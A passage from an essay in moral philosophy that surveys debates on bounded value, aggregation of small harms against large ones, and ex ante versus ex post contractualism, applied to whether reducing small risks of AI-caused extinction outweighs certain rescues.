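Kowalczyk also concedes that the argument's premises contradict each other when infinitely many people could be affected, and responds that "better" may have no single correct definition in such cases. The argument is about which outcome is best, and it does not show that a captain must always pursue that outcome.

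### Does it matter who lives in other galaxies?

If value has a ceiling, how close the world is to it may depend on people whom nobody alive today can affect. Beckstead and Thomas object that wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago cannot make it of trivial importance to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about ancient Egypt, adapted from an older argument against judging populations by their average wellbeing.

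This objection does not apply to every bounded view. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a bounded utility for the number of happy lives, *U(n) = −2^(−n)*. Adding a fixed number of past lives to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The curve 1 − e^(−N/4) works the same way. However, extending Russell's formula to miserable lives makes each one twice as bad as the one before, without limit. An arbitrarily small risk of enough misery would then outweigh a certain, serious loss, so the view avoids fanaticism about happiness but not about suffering.

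Distant people also matter again when their existence is uncertain and linked to the success of our own projects. Suppose a physics theory has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, a distant galaxy contains 200 billion happy people, and one of our projects would create a trillion more here. If it is false, the galaxy is empty, and another project would have a one-in-a-million chance of creating a billion people. On the curve 1 − e^(−N/4), the second project is far better, because the first can succeed only if total value is already close to its limit. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid view leads to such a case if happy lives count equally wherever they are.

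Wilkinson's main argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age, about which historians know little. Suppose that someone rejects fanaticism and prefers a safe option to a risky one. Given the right kind of uncertainty about how well life went in the Indus Valley, the risky option can be at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total of value, and more likely to reach some totals. The person should then switch to the risky option. Yet they know that if they studied the Indus Valley and learned the truth, they would switch back, whatever the truth was.

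Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than any of their possible results. If two such gambles are alike except that one is slightly improved, the improved gamble is better. But once its result is known, that result is worth no more than the other gamble. So a fanatic also prefers an option now that they would not prefer after learning its result, whatever it turned out to be.

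Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies has a similar weakness. If people elsewhere never mattered to our choices, we could add any distant gamble to both of our options without changing which is better. Russell tests this principle with lotteries that depend on how many flips a coin takes to land heads. Lottery *W* creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but create 1, 3, 7 and so on, so *W* is better than either. Creating *W*'s number of lives both here and in another galaxy should therefore be better than running *X* here and *Y* there.

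Suppose one extra coin flip links the lotteries. If it lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many as *W*. If it lands tails, they swap numbers. *X* and *Y* still have the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as *W*, so the supposedly better pair is no better. Either distant people sometimes matter, or something besides the number of happy lives matters.

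A narrower principle, which covers only gambles with finitely many possible results, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that there is any reason to accept it that doesn't also support the full principle, which leads to the contradiction. A bounded view can even keep the full principle if each region of the universe has its own ceiling, but then moving people from a full galaxy to an empty one would create value without making anyone happier, just as the charity raises its score by reporting one large rescue as ten small ones.

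Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the number of people we affect can still matter if there is a large population elsewhere. Suppose that *B* people, whom our choices do not affect, have an average wellbeing of *b*. Adding one person with a wellbeing of *w* changes the average by (*w − b*)/(*B* + 1). If *B* is enormous, adding another person with the same wellbeing changes it by almost exactly the same amount. So average and variable-value views count extra people almost in proportion to their number, as long as our choices affect few people compared with *B*. Even on these views, preventing extinction could then be very important if future people would be better off than the average person elsewhere, or harmful if they would be worse off.

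### Eight billion deaths near the ceiling

A limit on total value has its worst consequences for a civilisation that has almost reached it. On the curve 1 − e^(−N/4), where N is the population in billions, a civilisation of 100 billion people that lost eight billion of them would lose less than a ten-billionth of the greatest possible value. The same number of deaths today would destroy 86 percent of the greatest possible value, even though each victim in the larger civilisation would have as much to lose as anyone alive now.

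A defender could reply that the ceiling applies only to the value of having people exist, and that killing them is a separate harm to each victim. This is sensible, but if those harms add up without limit, the view as a whole is no longer bounded. Kowalczyk's argument then applies to the harms, and the view is again fanatical about rescues. If the harms also have a ceiling, further deaths become almost harmless once a disaster is large enough, which is the problem the reply was meant to solve.

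Beckstead and Thomas describe the same indifference within a single life. Suppose ten billion years of happiness come very close to the limit on value. One gamble gives an even chance of those years or an hour of misery. Another gives an even chance of 10^80 years of happiness or an hour and one second of misery. A person with bounded utility could choose the first gamble to avoid the risk of one extra second of misery, although the second gives the same chance of vastly more happiness.

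These problems matter less for a government deciding about AI today, because humanity may be far below the ceiling. Suppose an AI safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a health programme at the same cost would certainly save a million people. The safety measure can be better only if the ceiling is more than 125 times the value of today's lives. An official who accepted a ceiling of 1,000 times that value could reasonably choose the safety measure, while one who thought later generations added no value would choose the health programme.

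An official might also be unsure how high the ceiling is. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that later generations add nothing, and give a 10 percent chance to a ceiling of a million times the value of today's lives. If they average over both views, using the value of today's lives as a common unit, the safety measure is worth up to about 800 million lives, nearly all of it from the view they consider unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that people who use expected utility to handle moral uncertainty must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. They add that this may be a reason to reject the method. If the official instead acted on the view they found most likely, the safety measure would be worth 8,000 lives.

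## Can any number of small harms fail to outweigh one large harm?

Curves and ceilings change how fast a total grows, but they still combine different people's losses into a total. Some philosophers object to adding these up, at least when it would let a great many trivial benefits outweigh a grave loss to one person. If they are right, then in some choices the number of people who would receive the trivial benefits should make no difference, however large it is.

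### The transmitter room and the late train

The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. In *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, Munoz-Dardé (2005) observes that most of us would interrupt the match even if a hundred million people were watching.

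The same issue arises if a man has collapsed on a railway line and saving his life would make five million passengers ten minutes late. Together they would lose about 95 years, more than he can expect to live. Simply adding up the time would therefore favour letting the trains run, even though each passenger would lose only ten minutes and the man would lose the rest of his life.

Philosophers call the idea behind this reply the separateness of persons. A patient can sensibly accept an hour of pain now to avoid a week of it later, because the same person gets the benefit. When the benefits go to millions of different people, no one person receives the total. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka traces the modern unease about adding up benefits across people to John Rawls, who objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons, and to Thomas Nagel, who compared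 individuals' claims one pair at a time. A claim here is a person's moral call on help, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose.

The person with the most to lose need not always come first. Munoz-Dardé imagines a disease that kills one teenager in a hundred million. Researchers could find a cure if society gave them all the money it now spends on education, the arts and the humanities. Few people think society should do this, although a teenager with the disease has more to lose than any pupil does.

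### Does it matter how many people die?

John Taurek took a more radical position, ignoring numbers even when everyone faces the same harm. He would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz, 2024) points out that Taurek never said every rescuer must toss a coin, and that he thought a rescuer may save either group. But he also thought that someone who can save Bob and Cait together must not save only Bob.

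Taurek and his critics both appeal to equality. Muñoz compares their views to voting rules. Majority rule gives every voter one vote and unanimity rule gives every voter a veto, so both treat voters as equals. Muñoz concludes that equality cannot settle whether numbers count.

Scanlon and Frances Kamm argue that the numbers do count. They start with one person on each side, which is a tie. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, the second person's life has made no difference to the decision. Munoz-Dardé, following Elizabeth Anscombe, replies that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. In her view, a doctor who uses a scarce drug to save one patient instead of five has not wasted it, and none of the five can say that the doctor owed it to them in particular.

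Otsuka's reply to Taurek's side is harder to answer. Suppose four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three patients, and more pills would not help them further. The fourth would regain one limb per pill. The doctor always helps the individual with more to gain but refuses to add up different people's gains.

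If the fourth patient is due to get all three pills, the doctor should give one to another patient, because it would restore two of that patient's limbs but only one of the fourth patient's. The same reasoning applies to the other two pills, until each of the first three patients has one. But compared with the original plan, the fourth patient now misses out on regaining three limbs, while nobody else regains more than two, so the doctor should return all the pills to the fourth patient. Every option is therefore worse than some other. The doctor could avoid this problem by no longer comparing individuals' claims, but would then have no duty to prevent one person's death rather than another's paralysis.

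A person unsure who is right also has a reason to favour the larger group. *Never just save the few* argues that even if there is no duty to save the many, someone who thinks there might be one should never simply save the few.

Taurek's view would not justify a flat response to extinction anyway. A measure that saves all eight billion people also saves any given tenth of them, so choosing to save only that tenth would be like saving only Bob when we could save both him and Cait.

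### Partial aggregation

Most philosophers who sympathise with Jones want to add up claims in some cases but not in others. According to partial aggregation, we may add up claims against a stronger claim only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) gives the most influential version, which works as follows for a choice between two groups.

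1. Find everyone whose wellbeing depends on the choice. Each of them has a claim.
2. Measure each claim. It is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
3. Compare each claim with the strongest claim competing against it, and discard it if it is too weak beside that claim.
4. Add up the remaining claims on each side and help the side with the larger total.

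As an illustration, suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against quadriplegia 60 and a claim against a headache 0.001. Suppose also that we discard any claim less than a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor.

| Choice | Totals if every claim counts | Totals after discarding weak claims | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 1 quadriplegia | 100 or 60 | 100 or 60 | The dying person |
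| 1 death or 2 quadriplegias | 100 or 120 | 100 or 120 | The two facing quadriplegia |
| 1 death or 1 billion headaches | 100 or 1 million | 100 or 0 | The dying person |
| 1 death or 2 deaths | 100 or 200 | 100 or 200 | The two |

In the third row, the life takes priority because the billion headaches have no weight against it, not because their combined weight is smaller. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) describes the reason to cure a headache as "disabled" when a life is at stake. The same headache could still count against a lost finger.

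Voorhoeve's justification relies on sympathy. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015), a claim counts only if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their limbs than save a stranger's life, but much less easily with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

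Partial aggregation can be a view about which outcomes are better or about whom we should save. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, notes that Larry Temkin applies it in the first way, while Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve apply it in the second. On the second view, even if a billion headaches are worse than one death, we could still have a duty to prevent the death rather than the headaches.

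### Equal harms still add up

Partial aggregation therefore permits insensitivity to numbers only when the harms differ greatly in size. It doesn't support the answers in the bird study, where every bird faced the same death, or the people who cared less about saving 4,500 refugees when the camp was large. In both cases the claims are equally strong, so under this view we should add them up.

The view that no number of small harms can outweigh one large harm supports spending more on large rescues, since someone who ignores headaches when a life is at stake should presumably also ignore a cost of ten dollars per household.

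The same applies to human extinction caused by AI. Nobody has a much stronger claim than a person who is about to be killed, so on this view we add up all eight billion deaths, and extinction is far more important to prevent than a disaster that kills a tenth as many people. We also ignore trivial harms caused by prevention. If safety rules made an entertaining product arrive a year late, no number of disappointed customers could outweigh one of the deaths. Delays to new medicines would count, because patients who died waiting would have claims as strong as anyone's.

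Voorhoeve gives claims only to individuals whose wellbeing is at stake, and it is disputed whether that includes later generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. The verdict assumes that the deaths are certain. A policy that makes each death slightly less likely might satisfy only weak claims.

### From one death to ten billion headaches

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues against the claim that one death is worse than any number of headaches. He suggests that one death is better than a million broken legs, and that a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, one death is better than ten billion mild headaches.

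Anyone who doubts such large jumps can take smaller ones, from death to mutilation and eventually to broken ankles, sprained ankles and headaches. At each step, the harm is a little milder and many more people suffer it. To block the argument, a critic has to find a step where one case of the worse harm outweighs any number of cases of the milder one. The step from death to mutilation is the most likely candidate, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

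Temkin proposed something like a ceiling for each kind of harm. On his scale, two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. Norcross replies that each harm in the chain is supposed to be worse than the one before. The scores must therefore rise from 7, so the chain cannot end in a hangnail that scores less than 1. A defender of the ceilings has to reject one of these comparisons or, as Temkin was prepared to do, give up transitivity. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, warns that some arguments of this kind are invalid, but Norcross's conclusion follows if every comparison is true and "better than" is transitive.

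The argument is less damaging to views about whom to save. Tomlin thinks there is little reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive, since what we should do can depend on what else we could do. But these views still have to say what to do when all the options are available at once. In Mann's example, a rescuer can save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury or a million people from headaches. The injuries outweigh the death and the headaches outweigh the injuries, but the headaches are irrelevant when compared with the death, so for each option there is another that ought to be chosen over it.

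Voorhoeve solves this by comparing every claim with the strongest competing claim in the whole set of options. The headaches then no longer count, and the rescuer should prevent the injuries. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this solution fails. Mann also rejects it, because it gives implausible answers in other cases, and proposes a different rule for choices among three or more options. Otsuka accepts that ordinary moral opinion runs into a similar circle. In that circle, 25 steps lead from 34 million mild pains to one excruciating pain, and each step halves the number of people in pain and makes the pain slightly worse. So the existence of a circle is not by itself a special objection to partial aggregation.

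Norcross also has a more practical argument, about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, yet most people do not think that the country is obliged to impose one. They seem to accept some deaths for the convenience of many drivers. Those who would accept a limit of 50 can consider 40 or 30 instead. One might reply that nobody can tell which victims a lower limit would have saved. In response, Norcross imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city would be no better than listing the survivors' names and killing them one by one, even though nobody would ever learn whom the bomb had killed.

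The speed limit is a serious problem for the view that convenience can never outweigh a life. Drivers differ from the football fans in that each driver shares the danger as well as the convenience. Whether that matters morally depends on how strong a claim a small risk of death creates.

### The lifeboat that turns round

Tomlin found a problem that arises with only two options if people in the same group face different harms. Voorhoeve's rule compares a claim with "the strongest competing claim", which could mean the strongest claim on either side or the strongest on the opposite side. Tomlin argues that both readings give absurd results.

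Suppose that, in his cases, claims to avoid death, severe impairment and mild impairment have strengths of 100, 10.1 and 1.5, and that we again discard any claim less than a tenth as strong as the one it is compared with. A claim to avoid mild impairment then counts when compared with a claim to avoid severe impairment, but not when compared with a claim to avoid death.

| Each claim is compared with | Group A | Group B | Totals that count | Save |
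|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest on either side | 100 mild | 10 severe | 150 or 101 | A |
| The strongest on either side | 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | 100 or 101 | B |
| The strongest on the opposite side | 1 death | 10 severe | 100 or 101 | B |
| The strongest on the opposite side | 1 death, 1 mild | 10 severe, 1 billion mild | 101.5 or 101 | A |

In the first two rows, a lifeboat crew is on its way to Group A when it learns that someone there is also dying. The crew should turn round, because the dying person's claim makes the 100 other claims in Group A irrelevant. In the last two rows, adding one mild impairment to Group A and a billion to Group B sends the crew to A instead of B. The one in Group A counts because it competes with severe impairments in Group B, while the billion in Group B don't count because they compete with a death in Group A.

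Defenders often say that attending to minor harms instead of saving a dying person would disrespect that person. Tomlin points out that this does not help here. The crew was already willing to let the person in Group A die to prevent ten severe impairments, so it is hard to see how helping a billion others as well would be disrespectful. Mann's *The relevance view* nevertheless defends comparing claims with those on the opposite side.

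Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, offers a better repair, matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side before comparing it with more distant ones. This gives sensible results in both the last row and the second. In the last row, one of the billion mild impairments in Group B offsets the mild impairment in Group A, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death as before. In the second row, the mild impairments outweigh the severe ones, which leaves nothing to set against the death.

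Hart developed the rule in response to a dilemma in Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018). Suppose five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. A hospital merges its wards and can treat either the dying patient and the paraplegics or the people losing limbs and fingers. Hart's rule matches the lost limbs with the cases of paraplegia, which outweigh them. Nothing is left to outweigh the death, and the fingers become irrelevant. The hospital should therefore treat the dying patient and the paraplegics, although it would have treated neither group when the wards were separate.

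Hart shows that every version of partial aggregation has results like this and argues that they are acceptable. A football team can lose even if each of its players is better than his counterpart on the other team, because players affect one another, and Hart thinks claims do too. Horton objects that the right choice could then depend on whether a rescuer's arms are long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart answers that two decisions should count as one only if the choice made in the first limits the rescuer's options in the second, whatever the length of the rescuer's arms.

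Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, similarly defends the view against Horton's examples involving several decisions by rejecting the principles about choices over time that those examples rely on. These replies avoid outright contradiction, but they have the unattractive result that hospital administrators could change which patients deserve treatment by changing which wards they fund together. None of these problems arises when every claim is a claim against death, because then no claim is weak enough to discard.

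### Can anyone imagine a billion headaches?

Critics also doubt the intuition that supports partial aggregation. People who respond almost equally to 2,000 and 200,000 birds may be unable to judge reliably whether a billion headaches could outweigh a death. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, calls this position large-number scepticism and lists John Broome, Michael Huemer, Joshua Greene and Norcross among its supporters. Broome wrote of tens of billions of people that "these numbers are beyond intuition". Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, raises a related doubt about the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

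The standard test case compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with minute-long hangnail pains, each suffered by a different person. Many people are sure that no number of hangnail pains would be worse than the torture. But it takes about 525,000 of these pains to make up one year, and someone who tries to picture billions of years of them may picture only a few hundred.

Norcross gives a similar warning about a version in which one person lives for 32 million years. Two years of torture sound unbearable because they are a large part of an ordinary life, but they are the same share of 32 million years as 2.6 minutes are of an eighty-year life.

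Pummer accepts that we cannot imagine very large numbers but argues that we can extrapolate from numbers we can imagine. We are confident that two years of torture is worse than four years of hangnail pain, and equally confident about eight years, 16 years and so on up to 128. If some larger number would change our minds, our confidence should start to fall as we approach it. Since it does not fall, we have reason to believe that no number would change our minds, even if we could grasp it.

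A sceptic could extrapolate in the other direction. Ten thousand hangnail pains seem worse than one second of torture, and 20,000 seem worse than two seconds. Keeping the same ratio eventually leads to the conclusion that enough hangnail pains are worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that here many people do lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable. They doubt that any number of hangnail pains would be worse than that much torture.

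This is a fair answer to the opposing argument, but Pummer's own extrapolation is weak. Suppose that torture is a billion times as bad as a hangnail, minute for minute, and that pains add up. Two years of torture would then be as bad as two billion years of hangnails, and 128 years is less than a ten-millionth of that. Nobody's confidence should fall noticeably over such a small part of the range, so we should expect steady confidence whether or not there is a tipping point. We should also expect it from people who barely respond to quantity.

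Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers the psychological evidence, including the contingent valuation surveys, people's declining sensitivity to deaths, the limits of the brain's number systems and the stronger response to single victims. He concludes that none of it makes a convincing case for scepticism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* gives one reason to agree. The studies vary how many individuals suffer the same harm, so they show that people give too little weight to additional cases of that harm, but they provide little evidence about how people compare mild discomfort with extreme suffering.

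That is a good reason not to treat the surveys as a refutation, but the doubt remains. Anyone who judges a billion headaches by picturing one will feel that a death is worse, and will feel the same about any other number of headaches. They would feel this even if some number of headaches were worse than a death, so the feeling is poor evidence that no number is.

Partial aggregation has better support than this feeling. In Voorhoeve's test, we consider whether we can sympathise with one person who puts avoiding a headache ahead of another person's life. This requires us to imagine two people, not a billion. A sceptic can still deny that the answer for each pair settles what to do for a billion people, but that dispute is about the separateness of persons, and better arithmetic would not resolve it.

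## What does partial aggregation say about small chances of catastrophe?

If an AI disaster were certain to kill everyone unless a government acted, partial aggregation would count all eight billion deaths. But real policies only lower the probability of a disaster, so each person has a claim only to a slightly better chance of survival. That claim may be too weak to count when someone else will certainly die without help.

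### Two ways to count a risky claim

Philosophers judge the claims in a risky choice either ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the harm to whoever would turn out to suffer it. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) uses a case from Norman Daniels to show how far the two can diverge. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and nobody can tell which. One dose each would protect all five.

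Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest claim, because the medicine would save him from almost certain death, while a dose would remove only a one-in-five risk of death for each of the others. Ex post, the two sides have equal claims, because if Bernard gets the medicine, one of the five will die, and that person has as much to lose as he does.

Ex post claims must also reflect probability when it is uncertain whether anyone will die. The table shows the claims of the five healthy people in Curran's case and two variants, as percentages of a claim against certain death.

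| Danger to the five | Each person's claim ex ante | Claims ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one will fall ill | 20% | One claim of 100% |
| There is a 60% chance that exactly one will fall ill | 12% | One claim of 60% |
| Each has a separate 20% risk | 20% | Claims of 67%, 26%, 6%, 0.7% and 0.03% |

In the last row, 67 percent is the chance that at least one person falls ill, 26 percent is the chance that at least two do, and so on. Both methods give the same total in every row but divide it differently, which matters to anyone who refuses to add up weak claims.

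### Ten patients or a hundred million people at risk

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies the distinction to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and funding the research would halve that risk. Expected deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save five times as many lives in expectation as the treatment.

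Curran argues that all four views that restrict adding up claims still imply that Arthur should treat the patients. Two of these views never allow claims to be added up, and the other two allow it only for relevant claims. Each pair consists of an ex ante and an ex post version.

Ex ante, the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by one in two million. Anyone who compares claims one pair at a time will side with the patients, whose claims are almost two million times as strong as each citizen's. For a citizen with 40 years left, the research adds about ten minutes of life in expectation, which is what each passenger would lose if the trains stopped for the man on the railway line.

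Partial aggregation could favour the research only if such small claims were relevant to a claim against certain death. Curran argues that they are not, using a sacrifice test developed from Voorhoeve's idea of relevance. A claim to avoid one harm is relevant to someone else's claim to avoid a worse harm only if a person may refuse to suffer the lesser harm to spare someone else the worse one. For example, a person may not refuse to suffer a headache to save someone else's life, so a claim to avoid a headache is not relevant to a claim to avoid death.

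In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Most people would say he must cross anyway. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test, and the citizens' claims are as irrelevant as headaches.

### Deaths that come together or not at all

The ex post view seems at first to favour the research. If each citizen had a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could truthfully tell the ten patients that he was leaving them to die to save about 50 others.

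But in the AI case, either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Even without the donation, there is a 99.9999 percent chance that nobody dies. Ex post, as ex ante, there are 100 million claims against death, each discounted to one two-millionth of its full strength.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, illustrates the difference with two groups of 1,000 people. The first group is on a ship that might sink and kill them all, and a rescuer can lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. People in the second group have a disease, and a medicine would lower each person's independent risk of death by the same amount. Either action saves one person in expectation, but the chance of saving anyone is 0.1 percent for the ship and about 63 percent for the disease.

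Curran argues that when the deaths would come together, adding up the claims repeats the mistake of letting the trains run. Arthur cannot justify himself to the patients by pointing to people he expects to save, and he does not expect any real person to suffer the loss that the total represents. The comparison with the trains is imperfect because no passenger loses more than ten minutes, whereas every victim of the catastrophe would lose the rest of their life. Curran's argument therefore depends on how unlikely the catastrophe is, and it weakens as the change in probability grows.

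A supporter of the research could also decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. A claim against death is relevant to another claim against death, so the 100 million claims would count and add up to 50 full ones. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of an island. If we compared the islander's undiscounted death with the travellers' convenience, no number of travellers could justify the route. This approach would therefore rule out imposing any risk of death, however small, for the sake of a lesser benefit.

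### High stakes and future people

Curran's main target is longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the claim that we often ought to do whatever is best for the distant future. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) objects to their use of the stakes principle, which holds that ordinary moral limits on doing what is best give way when enough is at stake.

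The principle seems right when someone lies to a murderer to save ten people, but in that case each of the ten has more to lose than the murderer does from hearing a lie. Heikkinen contrasts this with letting one person die to prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe. The total harm from the broken nails might be enormous, but each nail would matter little to the person who broke it, so someone who rejects adding up trivial claims has no reason to apply the principle in this case.

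In Heikkinen's AI example, a donor can give a million dollars in cash to about a thousand very poor households or spend it on AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views that restrict aggregation favour the households, but still advises longtermists to argue against these views instead of adapting to them, because adapting would rule out most longtermist projects.

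Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, examines what contractualism implies. This is Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, people may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and different people's objections can't be added together. Future people raise the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will be born, so people born after a harmful policy might never have existed without it, and it is unclear whether they can complain about it.

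Curran sets this difficulty aside and assumes that future people have the same kinds of claims as anyone else. Their claims are still weak, because we can rarely do anything likely to benefit a particular person thousands of years from now. Leaving money in trust and speeding up progress may be exceptions, but bringing progress forward by five years would probably do little for each person.

Curran also assumes that the number of future people is fixed, which leaves out the most distinctive effect of extinction, that it prevents future people from existing. Heikkinen suggests that being brought into existence may benefit a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that contractualists owe no justification to people who will never exist. On that view, nobody could object to never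 having been born, so the contractualist case for preventing extinction would rest mainly on the people extinction would kill.

### A city beneath a volcano

The same reasoning applies to ordinary disasters. In another of Curran's cases, a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. A government can pay for either an engineering project that would make the city safe or an expensive treatment that would save one patient. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but each inhabitant's claim is one two-thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death. Curran accepts that it is hard to believe the government should choose the patient.

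Curran suggests two ways for an ex post contractualist to avoid this result. One is to justify a whole programme instead of each project. A single project will probably never save anyone, but a government that protected 2,400 cities from separate risks of this size would have about a 70 percent chance of preventing at least one disaster. However, a claim based on a 70 percent chance is weaker than a claim against certain death, so it could prevail only if the contractualist allowed some adding up of claims. Useless projects could also be justified by including them in a programme that was already likely to save lives.

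The other way is to consider a longer period. The engineering will work whenever the volcano erupts, so the chance that it eventually saves lives rises with time. But attempts to shape the distant future usually have a low chance of success because we cannot tell whether they will work, and considering a longer period does not raise that chance.

An AI safety technique that reliably prevented a known kind of failure would be like the engineering project, while safety research with no clear route to preventing a disaster would be more like an attempt to shape the distant future. But the catastrophe in Arthur's case would happen within the lifetimes of people alive now, so our ignorance of the distant future is no reason to think that a policy can do little for them.

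### Known and unknown victims

Critics of the ex ante view say that it favours people we can identify over people who are just as certain to die. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses an example from Otsuka in which a government can avert a disaster in two ways. The first would cause Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, to lose his leg. The second would expose 40 million Californians to a dust that will kill exactly one of them, who has an unknown genetic predisposition. If each Californian's claim reflects only a one in 40 million risk, the government should save Bob's leg even though a Californian will die as a result.

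Steuwer replies that the Californian with the predisposition already faces certain death, even if nobody knows who it is, and so has a full claim. But if a giant roulette wheel were to choose the victim at random, nobody would face certain death beforehand, and Steuwer accepts that the government may then save Bob's leg.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Heikkinen presents in simplified form. A million children will die unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first will fail to protect 10,000 of them, and nobody knows which ones. The second protects against the disease but will kill 10,000 children who carry a particular gene, and doctors know who they are. The first vaccine seems better, because it gives every child a 99 percent chance of survival. On an ex post view, there is no difference between them, since 10,000 children die either way.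 Frick holds that the strongest individual claim is only one of the things that make an act right or wrong, so he does not think a known victim should take priority over any number of unknown ones.

Ex post views can also imply that people should do something that is in nobody's interest beforehand. In another of Curran's examples, exactly one of a million people will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Each person would sensibly prefer the tiny risk to the nausea, but on an ex post view they should all take the pill, because the one death outweighs all the nausea. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes combining ex ante and ex post views by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

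Another objection is that two policies deserve equal treatment if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are spread across possible outcomes. Steuwer tests this principle with three threats to California's 40 million people.

| Threat | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| A roulette wheel chooses one victim | 1 | 100% |
| Each person faces a separate gun that has a one in 40 million chance of firing | 1 | 63% |
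| A gas has a one in 40 million chance of killing everyone | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

The principle treats all three threats alike, but the strongest ex post claim falls from a full claim against death in the first case to one 40-millionth of a claim in the third. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists have to give up the principle and therefore share some of the bias against unknown victims that they criticise in the ex ante view. The gas is a small-scale version of an extinction threat, so this bias does the most harm when the threat is extinction.

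Curran accepts that Arthur may treat equal expected losses differently, because expected values matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen. A strong reason to disagree is that a death is just as bad for the victim whether one person dies or everyone does.

Zameska rejects the principle for another reason. In one case, someone must either fire a revolver at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists, while the box may be empty. Zameska admits that the argument seems to give the same answer if the box might contain 100 people, and that this could be a reason to reject contractualism.

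Heikkinen also mentions Horton's objection that partial aggregation faces severe problems when choices involve risk or are repeated. Arthur's case illustrates the problem with risk. If the ten patients come from the same country, each citizen had a one in ten million chance of being among them before anyone fell ill. The research would have improved each citizen's chance of survival by one in two million, five times as much. Everyone would therefore have had reason to want a fund like Arthur's to support the research.

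Moreno accepts that people may agree on such a policy in advance, because it benefits each of them separately. This would be a good reason for a government to set its budget before it knows who will need treatment. Moreno adds that the argument does not extend to future generations, since people alive today already know they are not among them.

### When everyone's risk falls by one percentage point

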